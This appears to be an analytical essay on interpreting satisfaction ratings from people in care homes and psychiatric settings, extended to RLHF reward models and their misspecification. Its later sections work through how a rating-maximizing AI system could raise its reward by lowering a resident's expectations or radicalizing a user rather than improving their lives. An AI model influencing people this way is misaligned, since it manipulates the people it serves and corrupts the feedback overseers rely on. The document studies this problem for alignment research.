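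*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, the largest study discussed here, followed patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 62.6% of the 1,353 patients interviewed approved of having been admitted. The researchers had lost touch with a third of the original group, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42%, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 75%, if they all approved. Patients medicated by force were less likely to approve than the others (58% against 65%), while seclusion and physical restraint made no significant difference.

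People can also think that an admission was necessary without being glad of it, and a single approval rating would not separate the two judgments. At two hospitals in South Africa, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found that two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, an interview study, often acknowledged that inpatient or compulsory treatment had been necessary, especially to get them eating, but viewed it negatively overall.

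Later approval deserves weight. A woman who was sure that her neighbours were poisoning her, and who no longer believes it, probably understands her earlier situation better than she did at the time. But treatment also encourages patients to accept that they needed it. The South African study found that patients with better "insight" were more often pleased about their admission, but it used the same insight scale to measure whether they recognized the need for admission, so the two findings are not very independent. And 11% of the European patients were still in hospital when they gave their opinion, which made it harder for them to criticize their doctors.

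Harman's argument about gladness applies here too. A patient who met her closest friend on the ward may be glad to have been there, although a week of care at home would have been better for her.

### Do feelings, health and behaviour agree with it?

A rating is easier to believe when it agrees with evidence that does not depend on the same question. Kaiser and Oswald mention earlier studies in which people who smiled more broadly reported higher well-being about two years later, and others linking reported feelings to later health, earnings and length of life. They also note that some of the biological evidence is circular, because researchers must assume that people's reports of happiness are meaningful before they can conclude that happiness shows up in a certain part of the brain or in the bloodstream. A brain scan therefore can't provide fully independent support for those reports.

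Behaviour is often more helpful. The Institute on Community Integration's *Behavioral Outcomes of Deinstitutionalization for People with Intellectual and/or Developmental Disabilities* (2011) reviews American studies from 1977 to 2010 that tracked what people could do for themselves after they left institutions. Earlier summaries of this research found that everyday skills almost always improved after the move. This suggests that the institutions had been holding people back, however satisfied their parents were. It does not show that the residents had been unhappy there, since someone can gain skills after leaving and still miss the friends she had in the institution.

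Different signs of welfare can agree just because they share a cause. If staff give a resident a sedative, she may seem calm, stop trying to open the door, sleep through the night and tell an interviewer that everything is fine. Because the sedative caused all four signs, together they provide little more evidence than any one of them would. It would be worth checking her prescriptions before counting how many signs agree.

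When the signs disagree, which to believe depends partly on the theory of welfare. A resident may be cheerful all day but no longer able to climb stairs because she never walks further than the lounge. She is doing well according to a hedonist, but less well on a theory that counts health for its own sake. Not every bad feeling counts against a person's situation, either. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) point out in *What good is happiness?* that some grief reflects the value of what a person has lost. If the resident cries on her wedding anniversary, a mood diary will record a bad day that isn't the home's fault.

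### Does it survive information and safety?

A high rating is weak evidence of high welfare if the person would lower it after learning what else she could have, or once she was sure that nobody would punish her for complaining. These are separate problems, and an interviewer who addresses both at once will not know which one affected the rating. The invented figures below show average ratings from four randomly assigned groups of residents.

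| Who asks | Not told about other options | Told about other options |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff | 8 | 7 |
| An outsider, in private | 6 | 4 |

A staff member's presence raises ratings by 2 points among uninformed residents and by 3 among informed ones. Telling residents about other options lowers their ratings by 2 points in private but by only 1 when staff are listening, perhaps because people who have just learned of a way out don't want the staff to know they are tempted to take it. A home that told its residents about other options and then had its own staff do the survey would see ratings drop only from 8 to 7.

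People can have a formal right to refuse and still not feel safe. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a study by Eriksson and Westrin in which nearly a third of voluntary patients and about two-thirds of committed patients reported coercive measures during their stay. At follow-up, 38% of the voluntary patients and 51% of the committed patients said they had been violated as a person. An interviewer who relied on legal status would have treated the voluntary patients' answers as freely given.

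Information can distort a rating as well as correct it. An uncertain offer may provoke reactance, so the council should confirm an offer before anyone mentions it. A resident who hears how other people live may also start judging the same life by a higher standard and rate it lower. Her new rating would be better informed, but at least part of the drop would come from the higher standard rather than from discovering that she had been miserable all along.

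### Would the person choose it for someone they love?

People sometimes stop expecting things for themselves that they still want for others. A resident who says that going out is for younger people might be appalled if her daughter had to live behind a keypad-locked door. This double standard can mislead researchers who use anchoring vignettes, but here the interviewer hopes to find it.

The question should be about someone in the resident's own circumstances. She would not want a healthy 50-year-old daughter to live in a care home, so it would be better to ask whether she would want her sister to live there if the sister had the same memory trouble. The interviewer should then ask again, supposing first that the sister had nowhere else to go and then that she could have carers at home. A resident who says yes only to the first version accepts the home as the best of a bad set of options,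 and her rating of 8 should not be used as evidence that the options are good.

The parents of people in institutions were in a similar position, and their case shows how the test can fail. They presumably loved their children, but that did not make up for never having seen the alternative work, and they were very satisfied with institutions that they later ranked below it. Some may also have cared more about their children's safety than their freedom, because a parent dreads an accident but doesn't feel the boredom of a locked ward.

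People may also want the same limits for those they love because of the beliefs they grew up with. Nora might sincerely want her daughter to live as she does. That would be evidence that she isn't just pretending to be content with her own life, but it would not show that the life is good for either of them.

### Asking for a price instead of a score

These tests all try to establish whether a satisfaction score is trustworthy, but some economists would rather do without the score. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) argues that neither choices nor happiness can be the sole measure of welfare. People choose badly, and people with serious chronic illnesses often adapt and become very happy, so measuring welfare by happiness alone would make those illnesses seem hardly worth preventing.

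Fleurbaey and colleagues think satisfaction scores depend on a person's life, how she ranks possible lives, and the frame of reference by which she judges her own, such as her past or the people around her. They see the third as the problem and would keep only the first two. They compare an average person in Iceland, who can expect to live to 81 on about $36,500 a year, with one in Sierra Leone, who can expect to live to 42 on about $800. Even if both were equally satisfied, both would probably prefer the Icelandic life, so calling them equally well off would go against their own judgment.

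Equivalent income is a way to respect such judgments. It is the income at which a person would consider her life exactly as good as it is now if everything apart from income were at a reference level, usually the best possible. With a single constraint, this comes to

equivalent income = actual income − the most she would pay to be free of the constraint

Suppose a woman has £20,000 a year and lives in supported housing that locks its doors at six in the evening. If she would pay up to £5,000 a year to come and go as she liked, her equivalent income is £15,000. The table shows her case as she adapts, using invented figures.

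| Stage | Satisfaction rating | Would pay | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she moves in | 3 | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| She judges her life by a lower standard | 8 | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| She also stops caring about evenings out | 8 | £1,000 | £19,000 |

The method handles the first change well. Her rating rises by five points because she has stopped comparing her life with a better one, but her equivalent income stays at £15,000 because she would still give up just as much to have that better life. The method fails with the second change, where her preference itself has adapted and she would now give up only £1,000 to have the door unlocked. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that a person's ranking may rest on poor information or "questionable social customs", and claim only that satisfaction scores are not the best way to correct it.

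Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that respect for people's own preferences conflicts with a rule that may seem simpler than using the payments: anyone with more money *and* more freedom is better off. Suppose Joan scores 5 for money and 2 for freedom, while Meg scores 4 and 1. Joan has more of both, so by this rule she is better off than Meg. Meg cares mostly about money and prefers her life to one with 2 for money and 5 for freedom. By the same rule, Meg would be better off in that life than Joan would be with 1 and 4. But Joan cares mostly about freedom and would rather have 1 and 4 than what she has now. Together, these steps imply that Joan is better off than herself.

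Equivalent income avoids the circularity because it compares people's incomes in a hypothetical situation where neither is constrained. Someone still has to choose the reference level, which is an ethical decision that survey data can't settle.

Finding out what people would pay is difficult. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a pilot study near Marseille in which researchers asked 542 people how much spending they would have given up for a year of perfect health. About 20% refused to answer or did not know. Of the rest, 20% would not accept any drop in income, even to avoid health problems they had actually had. In a smaller study, the question puzzled some people because they thought better health would let them spend more.

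Da Costa and colleagues also give the example of a housebound person who cannot picture an ideal social life even when instructed to in a survey. They suggest that people may struggle to separate what they want from what is available to them. This is a serious weakness for studies of constraint, because the method was meant to separate the two.

Researchers can also infer the payments from satisfaction surveys, by comparing how much a constraint lowers people's scores with how much money raises them. Early estimates by Fleurbaey and colleagues for about 5,300 Russians in 2000 imply that being unemployed lowered satisfaction about as much as losing 70% of household spending. That seems too high, possibly because errors in measuring income make money appear to matter less than it does, which inflates the payment for everything else. The choice of measure matters in practice, because *Happiness,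 Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, which uses several years of the same Russian survey, found that equivalent income and satisfaction scores identify different groups as the worst off.

Adaptation can affect these estimates too. If people in locked housing are hardly less satisfied than others, the calculation will put a low price on the lock. Da Costa and colleagues report that a study of slums in Delhi, using this approach, produced relatively low valuations of health and education. This may be because people there had more urgent needs or because they had learned not to hope for much from schools and clinics, and the estimates alone can't distinguish between the two.

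### Testing the resident's 8

Because of her dementia, the resident could not put a yearly price on being able to use the front door. She can say whether she likes the home, and she could still make trade-offs between things she knows, such as whether she would give up her favourite television programme to go for a walk. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|
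| Leaving | She can't leave, but other residents with low ratings were quicker to accept places elsewhere | Ratings in this home carry some information, but her staying shows nothing |
| Experience of the alternative | During two weeks at her daughter's house with carers, she rates her days 6 and asks to go back | She prefers the home to this alternative, at least after a short trial |
| Feelings, health and behaviour | She eats well and is usually cheerful, without sedatives, but stands at the front door most afternoons | Her days are mostly pleasant, but the lock still bothers her |
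| Information and safety | An outsider she trusts tells her that the offer of care at her daughter's house is firm, and she rates the home 7 | Fear and ignorance explain little of the 8 |
| Someone she loves | She would want her sister to live there, "but not shut in" | She endorses the home but not the lock |

The interviewer should collect her ratings during the stay at her daughter's house, because she may not remember the stay a week later. Two weeks may also be too short for her to settle in, so a longer trial could change the result.

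These results would give the council good grounds for letting her stay, without it having to claim to know better than she does what makes her happy. But her 8 would not justify the keypad, because she has never rated the home without it. Her afternoons at the door and her answer about her sister both suggest that she would prefer the home without the keypad. If she would be in danger on the road outside, that might still justify the lock, regardless of her rating. Staff could begin by taking her out every afternoon and seeing whether she still goes to stand at the door.

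## What does a reward model learn from ratings given under constraint?

The council could spend weeks finding out what one resident's 8 means, but a company with ratings from thousands of residents cannot do that for each of them. Suppose the company is building an AI adviser to help families decide where an older relative should live. It first trains a reward model, a program that uses people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate other options. It then trains the adviser to give answers that score well on the reward model. AI companies commonly train language models with this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the residents could choose only between care homes, the reward model may give independent living a low score that none of their answers supports, and the adviser may steer families away from it.

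### How a reward model is fitted

Raters usually compare two options rather than scoring one. The reward model gives each option a score, r, and the company needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

How often raters choose A depends only on the gap between the two scores. They choose it half the time when the gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 4.

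Fitting the model means inferring scores from choices. Suppose two homes differ only in that one has a garden, and residents choose that one 88% of the time. The formula gives 88% when the score gap is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so that gap fits the choices best. With thousands of comparisons between many options, the software starts from arbitrary scores, calculates how probable they make the raters' choices, and adjusts them to make those choices more probable. In most reward models, a neural network computes each score from a description of the option, so evidence that residents like gardens also changes the scores of homes that nobody has compared.

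Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each option has a single score, which is the same for every rater and does not depend on what else is on offer. They also assume that raters choose the higher-scoring option more often than not, make more mistakes when the scores are close, and could actually have had either option.

The first assumption hides differences between people. The 88% could mean that every resident would choose the garden 88 times out of 100, or that 88 residents in 100 always want a garden and the other 12, who have hay fever, never do. The fitted gap is 2 in both cases, so the adviser would recommend a garden to the 12 as well. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that using a single reward model implicitly assumes that preferences are stable and similar enough for one objective to represent everybody.

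The size of the gap depends on what we assume about mistakes. If all residents wanted a garden and never made mistakes, they would all choose it, and we would learn which home they prefer but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the form the formula assumes. If residents instead always preferred the garden but ticked a box at random 24% of the time, 88% would still choose the garden (76% plus half of 24%), whether they cared about it a lot or hardly at all.

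### Options that nobody compared

The choices about gardens contain no information about living independently. If someone enters a description of independent living, the reward model will still produce a score, but by extrapolation.

A simple reward model might add 2 points for a garden and add or subtract points for a locked front door. If every home in the data has a locked door, the choices provide no evidence about how many points the lock should get, and the software leaves the value at 0. The model then gives an unlocked flat with no garden the same score as a locked home with no garden, and 2 points less than a locked home with a garden. It gives no value to being able to go out because nobody in the data could.

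Collecting more choices between homes would not help, because Skalse and colleagues prove that even infinitely many comparisons leave the reward for outcomes people cannot reach undetermined. If someone then uses the reward model where very different outcomes are possible, its scores depend mostly on the software's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to fill gaps one way rather than another. This is the result in the ideal case, where raters follow the formula exactly.

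Companies can also use people's behaviour to try to infer what they want, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This creates a further problem when an action can lead to several outcomes. Suppose the resident presses a buzzer at the front door every afternoon. Half the time a carer takes her out, and half the time a carer leads her back to the lounge. From her behaviour we might learn that pressing the buzzer is worth 3 points to her on average, but not which outcome she prefers. Going out could be worth 8 points and being led back −2, or going out could be worth −2 and being led back for a chat and a biscuit 8.

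The two explanations fit her behaviour equally well while she lives in this home. If she moved to one where the buzzer always opened the door, the first would imply that pressing it was worth 8 to her, and the second −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from behaviour can be wrong by any amount when actions have different consequences in the new setting. Asking the resident which outcome she prefers would show which explanation is right, so comparisons have an advantage over observed behaviour when people can answer them safely.

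### Options that were never on offer

The company could make a worse mistake than leaving independent living out of the data. Suppose a council form lists both "care home" and "independent living", and the company treats each of 100 residents as having chosen the care home over independent living, though none of them could have lived independently. The table shows how well different reward gaps in favour of the home would fit these 100 records.

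| Gap in favour of the home | Probability that one resident chooses the home | Probability that all 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | about 3 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.5% |

A larger gap always fits better, so the software keeps lowering the score for independent living until something stops it, usually regularization, which is a penalty for extreme scores. If the penalty is half the square of the gap, 10 such records produce a gap of 1.6, 100 produce a gap of 3.4, and 1,000 produce a gap of 5.2. No resident has ever refused to live independently, but the more people the council confines, the more strongly the reward model will predict that people would refuse.

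*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes he considered both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated people and robots on four grids containing patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot used that choice to infer how bad lava and delay were. They then compared a robot that assumed the correct set of routes with one that assumed a wrong set. They called the difference in the robots' later performance "regret" and measured it in points, with reaching the goal worth 2. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

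| Could the person pick the best route? | Robot's error about the other routes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Added some | 0.228 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Left some out and added others | 2.059 |

When the person could pick the best route, the errors roughly cancelled out. They did harm on average only when the best route was unavailable to the person and the robot did not account for this. A resident who would be best off living independently is in that position.

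The last row is the worst because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot assumes were available. Suppose the resident chose the home over a hospital ward. A company that thinks she chose between the home, a flat and her daughter's house would see her pick the worst of the three. It might conclude that she likes locked doors, when in fact she dislikes them. If it had also known about the ward, it would at least have seen her turn down something worse.

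These figures are rough because each row covers only 24 simulated cases, and results within the last two rows vary so much that neither average is clearly different from zero by the usual test. The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually chose an equally good route despite its error. No human raters took part, and the researchers mostly generated the sets of routes at random. In a separate simulation with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava, which produced a regret of 0.666. A resident who hasn't been told about home care would make a similar omission.

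Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few, because it makes the worst kind of error less likely. That may be sensible for a robot that has to guess, but it is poor advice for a company that could ask residents which options they had. Counting independent living as an option when residents could not choose it lowered its score in the first table. The company could not detect this mistake from the data, because it would see only that nobody chose independent living. It would eventually notice if it had left out an option that people did have, because somebody would choose it. The company would do better to record which options each resident had when they answered, and to treat the score for independent living as unknown.

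### Scores from different groups

Satisfaction scores do not depend on a list of alternatives in this way, so the company might use them instead. Suppose residents rate life in the home 8 on average, and people who live independently rate their own lives 7. The company also finds some people who have lived both ways, and 75% of them choose independence.

A reward model trained on the pooled scores will predict 8 for the home and 7 for independence, so the adviser will recommend the home. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons will favour independence by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The company cannot average the two results, because the satisfaction scale and the Bradley–Terry model use different units.

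Under the formula rating = 5 + (state − standard), the scores could come out in the wrong order. If the home is worth 5 and residents judge it by a standard of 2, they rate it 8. If independence is worth 8 and outsiders judge it by a standard of 6, they rate it 7. Someone who compares the two directly is likely to judge both by the same standard, which then cancels out. Collecting more scores would make both averages more precise but wouldn't correct their order.

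The company also cannot correct for the residents' low standard from the scores alone, because no resident has rated independence and no outsider has rated the home. Comparisons have a similar limit. Xing (2026) explains in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, and only when a chain of comparisons connects all the options. If residents compare only homes and outsiders compare only flats, each group of options has its own constant, and the software can raise or lower every flat's score by the same amount without changing how well it fits the data.

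People who have lived in both can compare them. Like the former colostomy patients, they may be untypical or misremember what it was like, but their choices are still a better guide for the adviser than the pooled scores.

### What choices cannot reveal

So far the company's problems have come from missing or mislabelled options. But even a complete record of a person's actions would not establish what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the causes of behaviour into what a person wants and her "planner", meaning how she turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

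Suppose the staff switch off the keypad and the resident still spends every day in the lounge. At least three explanations predict this behaviour.

| What she wants | How she acts |
|---|---|
| To stay in | She does what she wants |
| To go out | She does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She keeps to her routine whatever she wants |

Watching her for longer cannot rule out any of these explanations, since they all predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest one does not help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner is like adding two minus signs, which hardly makes the program longer, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. They also argue that a realistic account of a person, with all her biases,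 is probably more complicated than some absurd ones. This last argument is informal, and the proof holds only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

The resident might want to go out but stay in the lounge because she thinks the staff would be colder to her if she left. A company that assumes people do what they like best, and doesn't know about her fear, will infer that she likes the lounge. Asking her does not fully solve this, because the same fear may lead her to say whatever is safe.

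Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about what people value or how they choose, and that observing the behaviour can't supply them. The Bradley–Terry model includes one such assumption, that people more often pick what they value more. People also judge one another's wishes every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions. So the company can make progress, but it has to decide, for example, how much less to trust an answer given in front of staff, because it can't work that out from the choices alone.

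Small errors in these assumptions may matter too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee accurate inferences with even a tiny error about what the person does or what her actions lead to. Assuming that the buzzer opens the door, for example, is an assumption about what her actions lead to. A method without a guarantee can still usually work, though, as the median results of Freedman and colleagues suggest.

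### Raters who miss things or change their minds

Residents who can choose freely may still overlook something important. Xing models this by replacing the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in value the rater would see between the options if she considered everything relevant. Attention is how much of this difference affects her choice. The default is a tendency to choose one option for some other reason, such as familiarity or being first on the page.

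Suppose 60% of residents choose one home over another, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model. The homes could be nearly equal, with a true gap of 0.4 and an attention of 1. Or one could be much better, with a true gap of 4, but with an attention of only 0.1 because the rules about going out are on page nine of the brochure. The model treats both cases as a near tie.

A default can lead a reward model to rank a worse option above a better one. If independence is better for residents by 1 but familiarity pulls them towards the home by 2, the home comes out ahead by 2 − 1 = 1, and 73% will choose it. The reward model will count the pull of familiarity as part of the home's value. Some of that pull may reflect a real benefit for a resident who has friends there.

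Uneven attention can produce the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair. The table adapts one of Xing's numerical examples to a flat and two homes, with no defaults.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Share who choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or home with garden | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Flat or home without garden | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Home with garden or home without | 1 | 2 | 88% |

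A garden is easy to see, but the value of coming and going as one likes is harder to judge from a description. Most raters prefer the flat to either home. But if they compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the home with a garden slightly ahead, at about 1.1, with the flat at 1.0 and the home without a garden at 0. These scores are a compromise, because the gaps between scores have to add up. If the flat scores 0.4 above the home with a garden, and that home scores 2 above the one without, then the flat should score 2.4 above the one without, and 92% of raters should prefer the flat in that comparison. Only 60% do, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

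Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. In about 15,000 votes on 32 models, the inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the pattern in the results, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence that no single set of scores produced the votes. But the misfit was small and, as Xing acknowledges, could come from pooling different people and questions rather than from limited attention. These votes are not evidence that errors as large as the one in the example with the flat are common.

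People also change their answers when asked the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions spread over up to two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable than for people who were stable in both.

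The choices did not show whether people had thought harder or just got tired, so Keswani and colleagues could not say which answers a model should follow. A company with several years of data on residents would have the same problem. Suppose a woman chooses a flat over the home in her first week and the home over the flat two years later. A model fitted to both answers will give the two options equal scores, as it would for someone who had never cared where she lived. Recording the date of each answer would show that her answers had changed over time, but not whether she had come to like the home or given up on the flat.

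Response times might help to separate a close call from a strong preference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made nearly 32,000 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified system for inferring a new person's preferences from examples of her choices can go wrong even with unlimited examples, and that response times can supply the missing information. But a resident might hesitate for other reasons, such as dementia or a carer standing behind her.

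### Training raters to fit the formula

A company could train raters to judge the way its formula assumes they do, rather than change the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it moves around a grid. Raters compared pairs of short paths, and could judge each path by the points it earned or by how close its moves came to the best available.

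The difference matters a lot for people with few options. A woman in a locked home might have a day worth 5, the best she could have had there. A woman who lives independently might have a day worth 7 when she could have had one worth 10. The second day is better by 2 if days are judged by how they turned out, but the first is better by 3 if they are judged by how close they came to the best possible day. If raters judge in the second way and the company thinks they are judging in the first, it will conclude that people have better days in locked homes.

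When raters in the experiments had no training, their choices fitted a model based on the best available moves better than one based on points. They were comparing paths that started from the same place in a game, so this is only weak evidence about how people compare lives with different options.

In the original game, ten raters per group learned to judge paths either by counting points or by another method, and their choices moved towards the method they learned. When other raters trained in one game and then rated paths in another, only the training in counting points carried over, possibly because the other method was tiring to calculate. Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine raters per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly shifted choices towards counting points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly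 shift them towards the other method.

These samples are tiny, but a company could cheaply copy the idea by asking residents which home would be better to live in, so that nobody thinks the question is about who has coped best. Training residents more heavily is riskier. A company could train them all to prefer whichever home has more staff, and the formula would then fit their choices very well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change only how people expressed their preferences, and they could check the results because they had told raters in advance how many points everything was worth. A company couldn't make the same check, because nobody has such a list for residents' lives.

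### Choosing between two poor answers

The rating task is itself a constraint, because it limits the answers a rater can give. Suppose a resident asks the adviser how to complain about a carer, and the company asks raters to choose between two draft replies. Both tell her not to make a fuss, one politely and the other rudely. If 88% choose the polite reply, the fitted gap between their scores is 2. The scores could be 2 and 0, or −8 and −10, since the formula gives 88% in both cases. An excellent reply that beat a good one 88% of the time would also lead by 2. The choice shows which reply is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

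Letting raters choose a tie helps only if the company uses the ties properly, and researchers often leave them out. Xing dropped the 31% of Chatbot Arena votes that were ties, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded answers of "can't tell". Counting a tie as half a win for each side keeps it in the data, but treats two useless replies the same as two excellent ones.

The company could instead ask raters to compare each reply with a fixed reference, such as no reply, and set the reference's score to 0. If 90% of raters would rather the resident got no reply than the polite one, the polite reply scores −ln(0.9/0.1), or about −2.2, and the rude one about −4.2. Both scores are below 0, so the company can tell that it should use neither reply.

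The same change would improve the residents' own comparisons. A woman choosing between two homes could have a third answer, "neither". But she may not feel safe giving it if she thinks the staff will see it. If she picks one of the homes instead, the reward model will rate both as better than "neither".

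## What happens when a system is trained to raise such ratings?

A reward model only predicts how residents will rate things. If a company trains a system to earn high ratings, and that system talks to residents every day, the system can also change how they rate things. It earns the same reward whether a rating rises because the home has improved or for some other reason, such as lower expectations or fear. Improving the home is probably the hardest way to raise ratings.

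A training objective creates an influence incentive if it rewards the system for changing the rater instead of improving what she rates. This can happen without the company intending it or the system understanding what it is doing, because training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever has led to high ratings.

Suppose the company puts a voice system in each resident's room and trains it to maximize the total of that resident's monthly ratings. The system could widen her options by arranging outings and looking into other places to live, and she would rate her life 6 every month. Or it could lower her expectations by telling her every day that people her age are safer indoors and that other residents have it worse. She would find this depressing and rate the first month 3, but by the end of that month she would have stopped wanting to go out, and she would rate every later month 8.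 Over H months, widening her options gives a total of 6H, while lowering her expectations gives 3 + 8(H − 1), or 8H − 5.

| Months counted | Widening her options | Lowering her expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 12 | 72 | 91 |

Lowering her expectations gives the higher total rating if the company counts three months or more. A lower rating in the first month would only delay this. If she rated that month 0, lowering her expectations would give the higher total from the fifth month, when it would lead by 32 points to 30.

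### When the rater's standards can change

Companies usually train systems as if each person had one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the system might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can change the person's circumstances and her "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so scale recalibration can count as a change of reward function even if what she wants has not changed.

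In the example, the resident has two cognitive states, hopeful and resigned. She starts out hopeful and becomes resigned if the system lowers her expectations. The next table adds more invented ratings.

| What the system does | Monthly rating if hopeful | Monthly rating if resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Widens her options | 6 | 5 |
| Lowers her expectations | 3 | 8 |
| Nothing | 5 | 7 |

Once the resident is resigned, she finds outings tiring and likes hearing that she is right to stay in. She now wants something different from the system than she did when she was hopeful, so the company has to decide which of her ratings count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

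Three simple objectives give different results. Real-time reward scores each month by the reward function she has in that month. Final reward scores every month by the reward function she has at the end. Initial reward scores every month by the one she had at the start. In the table, aₜ is the system's action in month t, θₜ is her cognitive state in that month, and R(a, θ) is how she would rate action a in state θ.

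| Objective | Sum over H months of | Widening her options | Lowering her expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | R(aₜ, θₜ) | 6H | 8H − 5 |
| Final reward | R(aₜ, θ at the end) | 6H | 8H |
| Initial reward, if she starts hopeful | R(aₜ, θ at the start) | 6H | 3H |
| Initial reward, if she starts resigned | R(aₜ, θ at the start) | 5H | 8H |

Final reward favors lowering her expectations even if the company counts only one month, because she is resigned by the time she looks back on that month and gives it an 8. Initial reward prevents this as long as the company learned her preferences while she was hopeful. If it learned them after she had resigned herself, the system will keep her resigned. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

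Their example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and rates the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further exposure +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so under real-time reward the best policy for any horizon (the number of steps the objective counts) longer than two is to keep exposing him. Under final reward, converting him is best even with a horizon of one. Under initial reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts out ordinary. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps exposing him, and would convert him back if he lost interest.

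Learning a person's preferences again from time to time may not solve the problem of lock-in. If the company surveys the resigned resident every year, she will say each time that she would rather not go out.

Optimizing initial reward can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. The system encourages him to become one, and he turns out to hate it, with a reward of −10 per step under his new preferences. The system keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by his old preferences. In the same way, a system could keep trying to move a resident out of a home because she insisted in her first week that she must live alone, even though she has since made two close friends there.

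Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about real-time reward for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her. In the care home, the average is 8 after the change and at most 6 without it.

The result does not depend on whether the change is bad for her. Suppose the system instead persuades the resident to join a choir. She hates the first month and rates it 3, then comes to love singing and rates every later month 8. The totals are still 6H and 8H − 5. The system has again changed what she wants, but most people would be pleased for her. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A company that has only the ratings can't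 tell whether the system discouraged her or led her to love singing.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. They find that each one either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her so that later moments score higher |
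| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier views, so there is even more to gain from changing her |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her old preferences or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | Cannot help her do better than she would have alone, and can still reward harmful influence |
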